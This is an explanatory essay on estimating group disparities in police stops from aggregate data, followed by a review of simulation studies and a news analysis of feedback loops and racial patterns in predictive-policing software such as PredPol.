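District totals limit what each group's rate could be. In 1953 Otis Dudley Duncan and Beverly Davis worked out the highest and lowest rates those totals allow.

Police stopped 100 of Riverside's 1,000 residents. Group 1 has 800 members there and group 0 has 200. Group 1's stop rate was between 0, if none of the people stopped belonged to it, and 100 / 800 = 12.5%, if all of them did. Group 0's rate was likewise between 0 and 100 / 200 = 50%. One group's rate can reach its maximum only if police stopped nobody from the other group.

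*Ecological Regression with Partial Identification* (Jiang, King and colleagues, 2018) gives formulas for the limits on a group's rate. If the group makes up share X of a place's population and the place's overall rate is Y, the group's rate is at most Y / X or 1, whichever is smaller. It is at least (Y − (1 − X)) / X or 0, whichever is larger.

The lower limit on a group's stop rate is rarely useful in policing, because it stays at 0 unless police stop more people than the other group has members. That happens only in places where nearly everyone belongs to one group. If group 1 makes up 95% of residents and police stop 10% of all residents, group 1's rate must lie between 5.3% and 10.5%, which is fairly precise. But the rate for the other 5% of residents could be anything from 0 to 100%, so the average still doesn't show which group police stop more often.

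For the whole city of Riverside and Hillside, the limits allow either group to have a stop rate between 0 and 12%, so the gap could be as large as 12 points in either direction. To say more, a researcher has to assume something about how people behave or how police treat them.

### Two assumptions, two answers

The statistician Leo Goodman proposed the best-known method, also in 1953. It plots each place's rate against group 1's share there, fits a straight line to the points, and extends the line to shares of 0% and 100%. The line's value at 100% is the estimated rate for group 1, and its value at 0% is the estimate for group 0.

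The method works if a group's stop rate does not depend on the group's share of the local population. For example, group 1 residents would have to face the same risk of a stop in Riverside as in Hillside, apart from chance. With the figures above, Goodman's regression gives a stop rate of 12.67% for group 1 and −0.67% for group 0. A negative stop rate is impossible, so the assumption must be false for this city.

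Real data can produce much worse results. Plaintiffs in a voting-rights case against Los Angeles County used Goodman's regression to show that Hispanic voters supported Hispanic candidates and other voters did not. *Ecological Regression and Voting Rights* (Freedman, Klein and colleagues, 1990) examined the method and found that it put Hispanic support for one state assembly candidate at 231%.

Freedman and colleagues objected that Hispanic residents of heavily Hispanic precincts had lower incomes and less education than Hispanic residents elsewhere, and were more likely to register as Democrats. Their non-Hispanic neighbours differed from non-Hispanic residents elsewhere in the same ways. Freedman and colleagues proposed a "neighbourhood model", which assumes that the groups behave alike within each precinct and differ overall only because they live in different precincts.

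The two methods can give very different estimates for a single precinct. In one of the paper's examples, a precinct has 50 Hispanic and 450 other registered voters, and 40 of the 500 vote for a Hispanic candidate for sheriff. The neighbourhood model divides the 40 votes in proportion to each group's size, 4 to Hispanic voters and 36 to everyone else. Goodman's regression, using a line fitted to the whole county, assigns 9.2 votes to Hispanic voters and 33.3 to the others. These add up to 42.5 votes rather than 40 because the precinct doesn't fall exactly on the line.

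Party registration provided a check, because the true figures were available. Among registered voters, 66.8% of Hispanic voters and 53.5% of the others were Democrats, a gap of 13.3 points. Goodman's regression estimated the gap at 30.4 points and the neighbourhood model at 6.5. The neighbourhood model came closer, but its estimate was only about half the true gap. Freedman and colleagues were consultants to the county's lawyers, and a model that showed little difference between the groups suited the county's case.

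Applied to police stops, the neighbourhood model assumes that officers treat neighbours alike, so it sets d to 0 and returns the 4.8-point gap in the first row of the table. A police force therefore couldn't cite this result as evidence of equal treatment within districts, because the model assumes it. According to *Sixty Years of Goodman's Identity* (2018), most regressions of this type impose the neighbourhood model without their users realising it.

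### King's method and the dispute over it

In *A Solution to the Ecological Inference Problem* (1997), the political scientist Gary King combined Goodman's regression with the Duncan–Davis limits. He said the combined method worked in practice, though he accepted that no method could be accurate every time.

King's method uses each precinct's average to limit the possible pairs of unknown rates for its two groups. In Riverside, 0.8 times group 1's rate plus 0.2 times group 0's rate must equal 10%, so choosing one rate fixes the other. King assumed that the pairs of rates in all the precincts came from one bell-shaped distribution, cut off at 0 and 100%. The method estimates that distribution from all the precincts and uses it to find the most likely pairs for each one. No estimate can be negative or above 100%. But the basic version assumes, as Goodman's regression does, that a group's rate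 is unrelated to its share of the precinct.

Freedman and three colleagues reviewed the book in 1998, and their review was reprinted as *On “Solutions” to the Ecological Inference Problem* (2009). They tested the method on data for which they knew the truth and found that its estimates were far off and similar to those from Goodman's regression. The neighbourhood model did better. They also found the method's diagnostic checks unreliable, which is arguably the more serious complaint, since a researcher who doesn't know the truth has only the checks to go on.

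In *The Future of Ecological Inference Research*, King (1999) replied that the reviewers had misunderstood his approach and their own results, and had refused to share their data and software. The reviewers maintained in *Rejoinder to King* (2012), the online edition of their answer, that the method works on some datasets and fails on others, and that its diagnostics do not show on which datasets it works. King took a somewhat similar position in *Geography, Statistics, and Ecological Inference*, a reply to other critics. He claimed that the method withstands false assumptions better than Goodman's regression does, but accepted that how much better depends on the data.

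Later work supports the reviewers on the main point. *The Role of Confounders and Linearity in Ecological Inference* (2026) shows that King's method amounts to a particular form of Goodman's regression, which explains why the two tend to fail together. Kuriwaki and McCartan simulated 20 precincts in which 50.8% of one group chose a candidate. Goodman's regression estimated 50.9% and King's method 51.1%. They then added one unusual precinct, where the group made up 90% of voters and all its members chose the candidate. The true figure rose only to 53%, but the regression's estimate was more than 40 points too high, and King's was not much better.

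Kuriwaki and McCartan also tested several methods on real data about race and party where the true values were known. All of the methods tended to exaggerate the difference between racial groups, partly because Black voters in heavily Black neighbourhoods had a disproportionate effect on the estimates for Black voters everywhere. Someone who used these methods on police stops could make a similar mistake by treating the experience of heavily policed minority districts as typical of the whole minority.

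More data of the same kind would not solve the problem. Jiang, King and colleagues considered what happens if each group's rate rises or falls in a straight line with the group's share. Two lines take four numbers to describe, but the place averages then follow a curve described by only three, so they cannot determine all four numbers however many places a researcher adds.

They responded by estimating a range for the missing number. They tried this on 459 datasets with known answers and kept those that passed a consistency check. In these, the ranges were on average about 45% narrower than the Duncan–Davis limits, and they contained the true number more than 97% of the time. This is a good record, but it excludes the datasets that failed the check.

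### Assuming only a direction

Elzayn and colleagues' method, monotone ecological inference, requires a weaker assumption. A researcher only has to say whether some difference is positive or negative, not that it is exactly zero.

Their paper divides the overall gap D between two associations. The between-group association, δ_B, compares neighbours, and is positive if group 1 has higher rates than group 0 in the same place. The within-group association, δ_W, compares members of the same group in different places, and is positive if they have higher rates where group 1's share is larger. The two combine as follows:

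D = (δ_B + δ_W) / ((1 − γ) × Var(X))

In the row of the table where officers stop group 1 more, δ_B is 0.8 and δ_W is 0.48. The denominator is 0.64 × 0.25 = 0.16, so D is 1.28 / 0.16 = 8 points, as before.

Each of the older methods assumes that one of the associations is zero. The neighbourhood model leaves out δ_B, so its estimate is too low when δ_B is positive. Goodman's regression leaves out δ_W, so its estimate is too high when δ_W is positive. If both are positive, the true value lies between the two estimates, as it did with party registration in Los Angeles. The same holds if both are negative, because both errors reverse. Elzayn and colleagues call the condition that the two associations do not have opposite signs "contextual reinforcement".

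Their main example is Covid-19 vaccination in 3,115 US counties. They used each county's vaccination rate at the end of 2021 and its Republican share of the 2020 presidential vote to estimate the difference between Republicans' vaccination rate and everyone else's. The Duncan–Davis limits allowed anything from −77.4 to 52.8 percentage points, so they did not establish which group had the higher rate. The neighbourhood model gave −5.5 points and Goodman's regression gave −47.9. The first figure divided by the second is γ, about 0.11, which is low because most counties contain many people from both groups. When γ is this low, the two methods must give very different estimates unless both estimates are zero.

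There were good reasons to expect contextual reinforcement. If Republicans were warier of the vaccine, heavily Republican counties would be more likely to have officials and social norms that discouraged it, which would affect Democrats living there too. Elzayn and colleagues checked this by matching health records to voter registrations for about 1.3 million people. Republicans in the sample had lower vaccination rates than Democrats in the same county, and members of both parties had lower rates in more Republican counties. The sample wasn't representative of the country, but only the signs of these two differences had to be correct. With contextual reinforcement, the gap had to be between −47.9 and −5.5 points.

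Applied to the stops in Riverside and Hillside, the methods give these results for the whole city.

| Method | Assumption | Group 1's stop rate | Group 0's stop rate | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duncan–Davis limits | None beyond the totals | 0 to 12% | 0 to 12% | −12 to 12 |
| Neighbourhood model | Neighbours have the same rate | 8.4% | 3.6% | 4.8 |
| Goodman's regression | A group's rate is unrelated to its share of a place | 12.67% | −0.67% | 13.3 |
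| Monotone ecological inference | Contextual reinforcement | 8.4 to 12% | 0 to 3.6% | 4.8 to 12 |

The last row is an improvement because it establishes that group 1 bears the heavier burden. But contextual reinforcement is less certain for policing than for vaccines. Officers might single out members of group 1 mainly in Hillside, where the group is more conspicuous. Group 1's rate could then be higher where its share is lower, which could give the two associations opposite signs. A sample of individual stop records could help check this, as the matched health records did. The team earlier used similar reasoning about signs to study racial disparities in tax audits.

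Even if the assumption holds, the range includes 4.8, the gap that would arise if officers treated neighbours exactly alike, so the method can't show that officers treat neighbours differently. The vaccination results for single counties have the same limitation. In Contra Costa County, California, the estimated range was 50 to 77% for Republicans and 77 to 87% for Democrats. The ranges meet at 77%, so the two parties could have had the same rate there.

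### Taking account of how places differ

Another approach is to compare only places with the same recorded characteristics, such as income or region. McCartan and Kuriwaki (2026), in *Identification and Semiparametric Estimation of Conditional Means from Aggregate Data*, set out the condition under which this gives the right answer, which they call coarsening at random. Among such places, a group's expected rate must be unrelated to its share of the place's population and to the place's size.

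The condition is hard to believe without any recorded characteristics. As McCartan and Kuriwaki point out, it would mean that white voters in Seattle had the same average preferences as white voters in a heavily Republican rural area of Georgia.

Kuriwaki and McCartan illustrate the danger with the 1968 presidential election, in which George Wallace ran as a segregationist. In South Carolina, he did worse in counties with more Black residents. In North Carolina, he did better in such counties because white voters there supported him more strongly than white voters elsewhere. Someone who saw only the North Carolina county results might conclude that Black voters favoured him, but in a survey, only 0.3% of Black voters in the former Confederate states reported voting for him.

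To adjust for such differences, a researcher fits a regression in which each group's rate can vary with the characteristics of the place. The researcher then predicts the rate in each place if everyone there belonged to the group, and averages the predictions, giving more weight to places where more of the group live.

Comparing similar places works only if group shares still vary among them. Kuriwaki and McCartan suggest comparing counties where similar proportions of the population were enslaved in 1860, which would make the condition more plausible for the Wallace vote. But such counties also had similar proportions of Black residents in 1968, so little variation would be left to learn from and the estimates would be unstable.

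A more basic difficulty in policing is that the condition can fail because of the discrimination the researcher is looking for. Suppose officers are harsher in Riverside because most of its residents belong to group 1. Stop rates then depend directly on the group's share, and comparing Riverside only with places that have similar crime and income does not remove that dependence. McCartan and Kuriwaki provide a statistical test of the condition and a sensitivity analysis, which shows how far the answer could change if the condition is false. They recommend relying mainly on the sensitivity analysis because the test has limited power to detect a failure.

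Their condition also concerns a group's average over all places. In a single place, only the overall average is observed, and it is not enough to determine each group's rate. Tam Cho and Manski (2009), in *Cross-Level/Ecological Inference*, call this indeterminacy fundamental. With further assumptions, McCartan and Kuriwaki can calculate a margin of error for a group's rate in one place, but that margin does not shrink to zero as the number of places grows.

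### What an outsider can calculate

An outsider can calculate the gap in exposure to a place-based score without any of these assumptions, using each place's score, population and group shares. Most of the errors come from measurement. Census areas rarely match the 500-by-500-foot boxes on a crime map. If half of a census area's residents belong to group 1, and all the high-scoring boxes are on the streets where they live, using the area's average group shares for every box will understate the gap. A box in a town centre may have few residents and thousands of visitors, so the shares should describe the people who spend time there. Better data would reduce both errors.

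To compare how police treat two groups within a district, we need to know how many of the people they stopped belonged to each group. Police stopped 100 people in Riverside. If 80 of them belonged to group 1, both groups had a stop rate of 10%. If 88 did, group 1's rate was 11% and group 0's was 6%. If 60 did, the rates were 7.5% and 20%, and group 0 has grounds for complaint. Nobody can work out that number from the district's total, but a force that records the location of each stop and the ethnicity of the person can look it up.

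## Simulations: feedback between patrols and crime records

The calculations so far treated a street's score as fixed. But police choose where to patrol partly based on the scores, and what officers find on patrol can change the next scores. The burden on a street could then grow even if its crime rate stayed the same. Operation LASER's points system had a feedback loop like this for individuals, and a crime map can produce one for everybody on a street.

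### How a patrol changes the next forecast

The loop has four steps:

1. Software uses past crime records to predict where crime will happen.
2. Police send extra patrols to the places with the highest predictions.
3. Officers on those patrols come across offences, such as drug possession, and record them. Similar offences elsewhere go unrecorded because no officer is there to see them.
4. The new records raise the predictions for the patrolled places, and police return.

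The third step applies only to crimes that police discover. Residents also report crimes, and a burglary victim may well call the police whether or not a patrol car has passed. About 80% of reported crimes come from victims or witnesses and about 6% from police on the scene, according to *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024). If most records come from residents, the loop should be weak. It should be stronger for drug possession, which rarely has a victim to report it.

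Simulations can isolate the feedback loop because researchers either set the true crime rate themselves or estimate it from something other than police records. They can then compare that rate with where the software sends police.

### Oakland's drug records

The best-known simulation is by Kristian Lum and William Isaac. In *To predict and serve?* (2016), they used an algorithm published by PredPol, an American company that sold crime-prediction software to police. The algorithm divides a city into boxes and calculates the expected crime rate λ in box n at time t:

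λₙ(t) = μₙ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here μₙ is the box's background rate. The sum adds a temporary increase for each past crime in the box, where tᵢ is the time of the crime. θ is the average number of further crimes that one crime sets off, and ω is how quickly the effect fades. Only recorded crimes enter the formula, so an unrecorded drug offence adds nothing.

Lum and Isaac ran the algorithm on the Oakland police's records of drug crime to produce a forecast for every day of 2011. For comparison, they estimated where drug users lived by combining a national survey on drug use with a synthetic population, a computer-generated set of residents that matches the city's demographics. The estimated users were spread across Oakland roughly in proportion to population, but drug arrests were about 200 times as common in two clusters of mostly non-white, low-income neighbourhoods as in the rest of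 the city.

The algorithm, which had no data on anyone's race, would have sent police back to those clusters. Black residents would have experienced targeted policing at roughly twice the rate of white residents, and residents of other races at 1.5 times the white rate, although estimated drug use was about equal across the groups.

These ratios come from the records alone. To simulate feedback, Lum and Isaac did a second run in which they added 20% to the crimes observed wherever the algorithm sent police and fed the additions into later forecasts. The gap between the predicted crime rate in targeted places and the rate elsewhere then grew larger than in the first run. The 20% was an assumption, so the second run shows how the algorithm responds when police find more crimes, but not how many more Oakland's officers would have found.

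PredPol objected that it did not forecast drug crime or use arrest data. In the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum replied that the Oakland data included incidents that had not led to an arrest. The researchers had chosen drug crime because a survey offered an independent comparison. Isaac (2018), in *Human in the Loop*, added that a PredPol lobbyist pitching to San Francisco's police had listed drug crime among the offences the company could predict. However, The Markup (2021) pointed out that the Oakland study did not use PredPol's actual predictions.

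Another objection is that people don't always use drugs where they live. Lum answered that most drug use happens indoors, in homes or at social gatherings, and that about 65% of the recorded incidents were for possession, not dealing. This only partly answers the objection, because residents may call the police about open dealing on a particular corner, and a survey of users would not show where that happens. Some of the twofold gap could therefore reflect where people sell or use drugs in public.

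### An urn with two colours

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models the loop as an urn of coloured balls. One officer covers two areas, A and B. Each ball represents a recorded crime, red for A and black for B. Each day, a randomly drawn ball determines which area the officer visits, then goes back into the urn. If the officer discovers a crime, another ball of the same colour goes in. The aim is for each area's share of patrols to match its share of crime.

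In a simplified example, the urn starts with one ball of each colour, and the officer discovers a crime on every visit to either area.

- **Day 1:** A has one ball of two, so its chance of a visit is 50%. The draw is red, and the urn now holds 2 red balls and 1 black.
- **Day 2:** A's chance is 67%. The draw is red again, which makes 3 red and 1 black.
- **Day 3:** A's chance is 75%, but this time the draw is black. The urn holds 3 red and 2 black.
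- **Day 4:** A's chance is 60%.

The areas have equal crime, but two chance draws have given A more than half of the patrols. Later draws matter less because each new ball is a smaller part of the urn, so A's share settles. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, the share is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0 and 100%. A lower discovery rate makes the share settle more slowly but doesn't change where it can settle, as long as the rate is the same in both areas.

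When there are more records at the start, they affect the outcome more than chance does. If earlier policing left 80 records from area A and 20 from area B, A's share will probably settle within a few points of 80%, even though the two areas have the same amount of crime. On average, the feedback loop preserves the original imbalance indefinitely rather than worsening it, because the number of new records from each area depends on how often the officer goes there.

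If two areas' crime rates differ at all, the area with more crime eventually gets every patrol. Ensign and colleagues give the example of a 10% crime rate in area A and 11% in area B, where B should get only 52.4% of patrols.

With rates this close and equal starting records, however, a typical urn would have to hold billions of balls before B's share reached even 90%. Over any realistic period, the starting records and early luck would matter more than a one-point difference in crime. The drift is faster when the rates are further apart. It is also faster when software drops old records, because each new record then counts for more.

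### What residents' reports do to the loop

Reports from residents add balls for both areas, whichever area the officer patrols. Ensign and colleagues give reported and discovered crimes weights that add up to 100%, and derive a formula for the final share of patrols. For crime rates of 10% in A and 11% in B, the formula gives these results.

| Weight on residents' reports | B's final share of patrols |
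|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 1% | 91% |
| 10% | 62.4% |
| 50% | 53.6% |
| 100% | 52.4% (the correct share) |

Reports cannot remove the effect entirely, as Ensign and colleagues emphasise, but in this example a 10% weight on reports removes most of it. The loop is therefore a more serious worry for a map of drug crime than for a map of burglaries. The result also depends on residents of both areas reporting crime in proportion to how much there is.

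Ensign and colleagues propose a filter for records that police create themselves. After the officer discovers a crime, someone draws a second ball and adds the new record only if that ball is the other colour. If A has 90% of the balls, it gets 90% of the visits, but only 10% of its discoveries pass the filter. B gets 10% of the visits, and 90% of its discoveries pass. With equal crime rates, both areas add new records at the same pace, because 0.9 × 0.1 equals 0.1 × 0.9.

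Ensign and colleagues tested the filter using Lum and Isaac's data on the two parts of Oakland with the most recorded drug crime, which had 609 and 379 past incidents. Based on estimated drug use, the first area should have received 56.7% of patrols, but in the urn model without reported crimes it ended up with all of them. They also ran 300 simulations of PredPol's algorithm, each covering a year. Its forecasts varied widely between runs and did not settle at the correct share, but with the filter they fluctuated around it.

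The filter works without access to the software's workings. But a police force would have to mark every record as discovered or reported, and discard most of what its officers found in the places they patrolled most. The filter also corrects only for how often officers visit, so if officers in A write up minor offences that they would ignore in B, it counts the difference as real crime.

### Hot spots from random crime

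PredPol's algorithm can also create hot spots where none exist. In *A Data-driven analysis of the interplay between Criminological theory and predictive policing*, Chapman, Grylls and colleagues (2022) scattered simulated crimes at random over a grid of 1,600 cells, so no cell was more dangerous than another. They assumed that about 30% of crimes would enter the records regardless of the predictions, and that police would record more crimes where the algorithm predicted more. The feedback loop was visible by day 10. By day 48, the cells had separated into a heavily policed group and the rest.

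Chapman and colleagues conclude that the choice of model can create bias even when the data have none. Their last test suggests a narrower explanation. When they ran the algorithm without adding records from police patrols, it usually correctly identified the random crime as background. The hot spots came from combining the algorithm with extra records from patrols, and they did not appear when patrols added little to a higher baseline of recording.

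The feedback loop also depended on the amount of crime. One run that produced a loop had 16,000 crimes a day, or ten per cell, which is far more than any real neighbourhood has. With lower numbers based on English police data, the loop was weaker and the results were inconclusive.

Random hot spots like these would burden whoever lived there without singling out any group. The loop becomes discriminatory when it starts from records that over-represent one group's neighborhoods, as Oakland's drug records probably did.

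### When some victims don't call

Using only victims' reports should prevent most of this feedback, and PredPol defended its product partly by saying that it used no arrests. But victims in some districts are still less likely to report crimes than victims in others, a problem that Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021) examined in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*.

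Akpinar and colleagues used a survey of about 10,000 people in Bogotá, Colombia, from the first half of 2014. Across the city's 19 urban districts, between 5% and 18% of residents had been victims of crime, and between 13% and 33% of victims had reported it. The researchers simulated six years of crime to match these rates, including which crimes victims reported. They trained one model like PredPol's on all the simulated crimes and another on only the reported ones. On each of 189 days, each model picked the 50 highest-risk squares, one kilometre on a side. The researchers repeated the simulation 50 times.

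The model with complete data gave each district about the right number of hot spots. The model with reported crimes did not:

- In Usaquén, where only 13% of victims reported, it found 20.4% of the correct number of hot spots.
- In Kennedy, where 28% reported, it found 126.1%.
- A square in the Rafael Uribe Uribe district, where 15% reported, needed at least 2.7 times as much crime as one in Kennedy before the model marked it.

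A simpler model based on a moving average of past crime made similar errors, so the problem lay mainly in the data.

Akpinar and colleagues tried to correct the forecasts by dividing each one by its district's reporting rate, which brought the number of hot spots in most districts closer to the truth. But the model often chose the wrong squares within a district, because a district-wide correction raises every square's forecast by the same factor. Correcting each square would require separate surveys in hundreds of small areas. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) compares each area's reporting profile with those of similar areas and flags unusual ones, without trying to estimate the missing crime.

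The errors in Bogotá affected both rich and poor districts. Usaquén is one of the city's wealthiest districts, while Ciudad Bolívar, which also had a low reporting rate (17%), has large slums. Akpinar and colleagues show that a map made without arrest data can still send patrols to the wrong places, but the survey data did not include ethnicity, so they don't show that this burdens a minority. Some of the harm was too little policing, which residents of an under-reporting district might mind more than extra patrols.

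In the United States, the direction of the error is hard to predict. Akpinar and colleagues cite a study in which victims reported 44% of assaults to the police when both victim and offender were Black, compared with 25 to 33% for other racial pairings. But police conduct can also discourage reports. Isaac describes research from Milwaukee, where minority neighbourhoods made 22,200 fewer emergency calls after officers beat Frank Jude. A map based on calls would have shown some of that drop as a fall in crime.

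### Baltimore: fairer on average, worse over time

A fair test of PredPol should compare its algorithm with hot-spot mapping, an older method that smooths past crimes into a map of where they are densest. Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) did this for Baltimore in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, using two versions of hot-spot mapping. The short-term map used the previous month of crimes, and the long-term map used about a year of history, as PredPol did.

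The simulation ran for 300 days from 1 January 2019, using the city's real crime records. On the first day, every algorithm had the full history of recorded crime. After that, each received only the new crimes that simulated police had detected or residents had reported. An officer had a 50% chance of detecting a crime in the same neighbourhood, so two officers had a 75% chance between them. Semsar and colleagues tested eight settings, 20 times each, by combining three choices:

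- 40 or 400 officers;
- detected crimes only, or detected crimes plus a random 40% that residents reported;
- all types of crime, or aggravated assaults only.

On average over the 300 days, PredPol did best on most measures. Police using it detected the largest share of crimes in seven of the eight settings. The gap between Black and White neighbourhoods was smallest under PredPol in five settings when measured by average share of police, and in six when measured by police relative to crime. The long-term map usually had the largest racial gaps.

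The trends were less favourable to PredPol. The table shows in how many of the eight settings each kind of inequality increased during the simulation.

| Inequality that increased | PredPol | Short-term map | Long-term map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police numbers across all neighbourhoods | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Racial gap in police relative to crime | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Racial gap in share of police | 4 | 2 | 2 |

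Inequality also grew fastest under PredPol on most measures. The exception was the racial gap in share of police, which changed fastest under the short-term map in five settings. Some gaps narrowed only because patrols were moving from one group's neighbourhoods towards the other's, and they could have widened again after reaching equality. Semsar and colleagues warn that PredPol might lose its advantage over a longer period, but their simulations covered only 300 days.

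The result of the before-and-after test therefore depends on when it is done. If a law made police replace a list of names with a crime map, the measured burden could be smaller after one month than after a year.

Black neighbourhoods received more police on average in most of the simulations, but the neighbourhoods that most often received more than their share of police, relative to crime, were not always Black. When the algorithms used only assault records, Downtown, which is mostly White, topped this list, and the others at the top were mostly Black, including Sandtown-Winchester. When PredPol used all crime records, most of the neighbourhoods at the top were White, such as Mount Vernon and Canton.

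A large police presence downtown does not necessarily burden the people who live there, since officers could also stop workers and visitors. Semsar and colleagues also averaged over neighbourhoods rather than residents, so a neighbourhood with few residents counted as much as one with many.

The simulation also leaves out two sources of bias. It treats the city's crime database as a complete record of crime, although earlier policing may have shaped it, and it gives every neighbourhood the same 40% reporting rate. It can therefore show how the loop develops from those records, but not whether the records were fair at the start.

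### A second study of the same city

Barman and Barman (2026), in *Unmasking Algorithmic Bias in Predictive Policing*, simulated policing in Baltimore from 2017 to 2019 and Chicago in 2022. Every month they trained a neural network on the locations of recorded crimes and used it to position 60 officers. Each officer had an 85% chance of detecting any crime within 700 feet. They assigned each crime to a racial group at random, in proportion to each group's share of the neighbourhood's population, and divided the detection rate for Black residents by the rate for White residents, so a ratio of 1 means equal rates.

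The average ratio in Chicago was 0.22. In Baltimore it was 0.95 in 2017, 0.08 in 2018 and 15,714 in 2019. The 2019 figure is so large because the detection rate for White residents, the denominator, was close to zero in some months. The average difference between the two rates that year was only 1.6 percentage points.

The 2019 results are too inconsistent to show even which group the patrols would have burdened. Barman and Barman report a ratio of 0.51 in a separate test with the same number of officers, and about 0.08 in another. Both ratios mean that police detected crimes at a *lower* rate for Black residents, and the paper doesn't reconcile them with 15,714. It also reports 264 simulation runs, but the years, months and modes it lists account for only 88.

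Several differences in design help explain why the two studies disagree:

- **Feedback.** Semsar and colleagues fed simulated detections into later forecasts. Barman and Barman retrained their network on real crime records every month and left feedback over several rounds to future work. Their results therefore show how patrol locations vary with the data, not how a loop grows.
- **What they measured.** Semsar and colleagues mainly compared where police went. Barman and Barman compared how likely police were to detect a crime. A neighbourhood can have many officers and still a low detection rate if it has even more crime.
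- **How far an officer could see.** In the first study, an officer could detect crime anywhere in a neighbourhood. In the second, the officer's range was 700 feet, so moving a few patrols could change the result completely. When Barman and Barman cut the number of officers from 60 to 30, the ratio jumped from 0.084 to 7.7.

The studies agree that which group receives more police attention depends on the city, the year and the crimes in the data, so a police force can't assume that a result from Oakland applies to its own area.

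### Removing race from the forecasts

One proposal is to remove the inputs that reveal most about race. *A debiasing technique for place-based algorithmic patrol management* (Einarsson, Oestmo and colleagues, 2024) tests this on ResourceRouter, a patrol-planning product from SoundThinking, where two of the five authors worked. The method measures how much each input contributes to the forecast and how closely it correlates with residents' race or ethnicity. It removes the inputs with the worst combination of the two, retrains the model, and repeats this until no such inputs remain or accuracy falls too far.

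The method most often removed poverty rates, the share of rented homes and household income. Accuracy did not change significantly in any of the four police agencies where Einarsson and colleagues tried it. This could mean that the method made the forecasts fairer with little loss of accuracy. It could also mean that the remaining inputs contained much the same information, so the forecasts and the patrols hardly changed. Einarsson and colleagues left strict equality of patrols between groups to future work.

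Aiming directly for equal patrols involves a larger trade-off. Einarsson and colleagues describe work from 2018 in which George Mohler, who helped develop PredPol's algorithm, and others added a penalty to the model to make each group's share of patrols match its share of the population. The penalty worked, but it made the forecasts less accurate and lowered the maximum reduction in crime that the patrols could achieve. Semsar and colleagues found no general trade-off between accuracy and racial fairness in Baltimore, but they compared existing algorithms rather than forcing one to equalise patrols.

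Changing the data can also overshoot. Barman and Barman replaced 30% of their Baltimore training records with artificial ones drawn equally from each racial group. Before the change, police detected 3.4% of crimes assigned to Black residents and 6.7% of those assigned to White residents. Afterwards the rates were 4.9% and 1.6%. The gap was still 3.3 percentage points, but the rate was now higher for crimes assigned to Black residents.

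### Between the map and the stop

In the simulations that include patrols, the forecasts determine where officers go. Chapman and colleagues state that their simulated police use no intuition. Real officers may ignore the forecasts, or may already patrol the same streets out of habit. In either case, the software would add little to the burden of policing, even if its forecasts were strongly self-reinforcing.

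Most of the simulations also leave out deterrence. If a parked patrol car prevents burglaries, residents report fewer of them and the next forecast may fall. This would reverse the feedback loop, and Akpinar and colleagues point out that police might leave a neighbourhood because their patrols were preventing crime.

The simulated officers detect crimes but never choose whom to stop. The simulations can therefore help estimate the part of the gap in the earlier formula that comes from where patrols go, but not *d*, the difference in how officers treat neighbours. Officers on ten extra patrols could spend ten hours in a parked car or carry out a hundred searches of young men from one minority, and the algorithm would receive the same data if they recorded the same crimes.

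## Records of deployed systems: who lives where police are sent

Between 2018 and 2021, PredPol's software sent dozens of American police forces lists of boxes to patrol, and the company left copies in online storage that anyone could open. The files cover 38 cities and counties in enough detail to work out who lived near the boxes, but records of what officers did there are much less complete.

### Matching boxes to residents

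Reporters from Gizmodo, a technology news site, and The Markup, a non-profit newsroom, analysed the files, which they had found through a page on the Los Angeles police website. The files held 7.8 million predictions for 70 jurisdictions, including forecasts of oil theft in Venezuela and protests in Bahrain. The reporters kept the 38 American city and county forces with at least six months of data and dropped predictions from dates when a force was not using the software. This left more than 5.9 million predictions.

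Each prediction gave the centre of a 500-by-500-foot box and a shift during which to patrol it. The reporters looked up the census block group that contained each centre. Block groups were the smallest areas with recent figures on race and income, but in these data they averaged 28 blocks and 1,600 residents, while a box is about the size of one block. In each jurisdiction, the reporters took the 5% of block groups with the most predictions and the 5% with the fewest, and compared their residents with those of the whole jurisdiction.

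The table shows the number of jurisdictions, out of 38, where each group made up a larger share of these areas than of the jurisdiction as a whole. The counts are minimums because The Markup allowed for error in the census estimates.

| Residents | Areas with the most predictions | Areas with the fewest predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 25 | 6 |
| Latino | 21 | 7 |
| White | 8 | 28 |

The pattern is clearest for white residents. For Latino residents, 21 of 38 is only just over half. The average differences were moderate. The Black share of the population was 28% higher in the most-targeted areas than in the jurisdiction as a whole, which would turn a share of 20% into about 26%. Some places had much larger differences. In Jacksonville, Texas, at least 83% of Black residents lived in block groups that received more than 7,500 predictions in two years, compared with at least 23% of white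 residents.

Income followed a similar pattern. Households earning less than $45,000 a year were over-represented in the most-targeted areas of 27 jurisdictions, while those earning more than $200,000 were over-represented in only 8. In 10 jurisdictions, the software predicted crime on blocks with public housing nearly every day. The Markup analysed race and income separately, so its figures can't show how much of the racial difference would remain among equally poor neighbourhoods.

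Racial mix can vary within a block group, so the reporters looked at single blocks in 135 block groups whose overall mix had changed little since the 2010 census. In 89 of them, the block with the most predictions had a higher Black or Latino share than the median block. One block group in the Northridge area of Los Angeles was mostly white, but every prediction in it fell on a block where nearly all residents were Latino. The main analysis may therefore understate the racial gap, though these 135 were only 2% of all block groups and may not be typical.

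Some errors were in the opposite direction. In Farmers Branch, Texas, many boxes covered shopping-centre car parks in affluent, mostly white areas, and in Piscataway, New Jersey, many were traffic predictions for main roads. The analysis assigned these boxes to the people living nearby, who may have had little to do with the car parks or the traffic.

### PredPol's defence

The company, by then called Geolitica, accepted that the reports appeared to come from its software but called the data erroneous and incomplete. Its chief executive, Brian MacDonald, said Jacksonville had set up too many shifts and so received extra predictions. He also said at least 20 forces' files included test reports from after they had stopped using the software. The reporters had already removed predictions from outside each force's dates of use. They kept Jacksonville's extra predictions because the force had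 received them.

MacDonald's main defence was that the software had no data on who lived in an area. That does not answer the charge, since crime records can carry information about race even if they contain no racial data. He also said that if some neighbourhoods got more boxes, it was because their residents reported more crime. This argument is stronger, because residents who call the police more often may want more patrols, and a court considering indirect discrimination would have to take that seriously as a justification.

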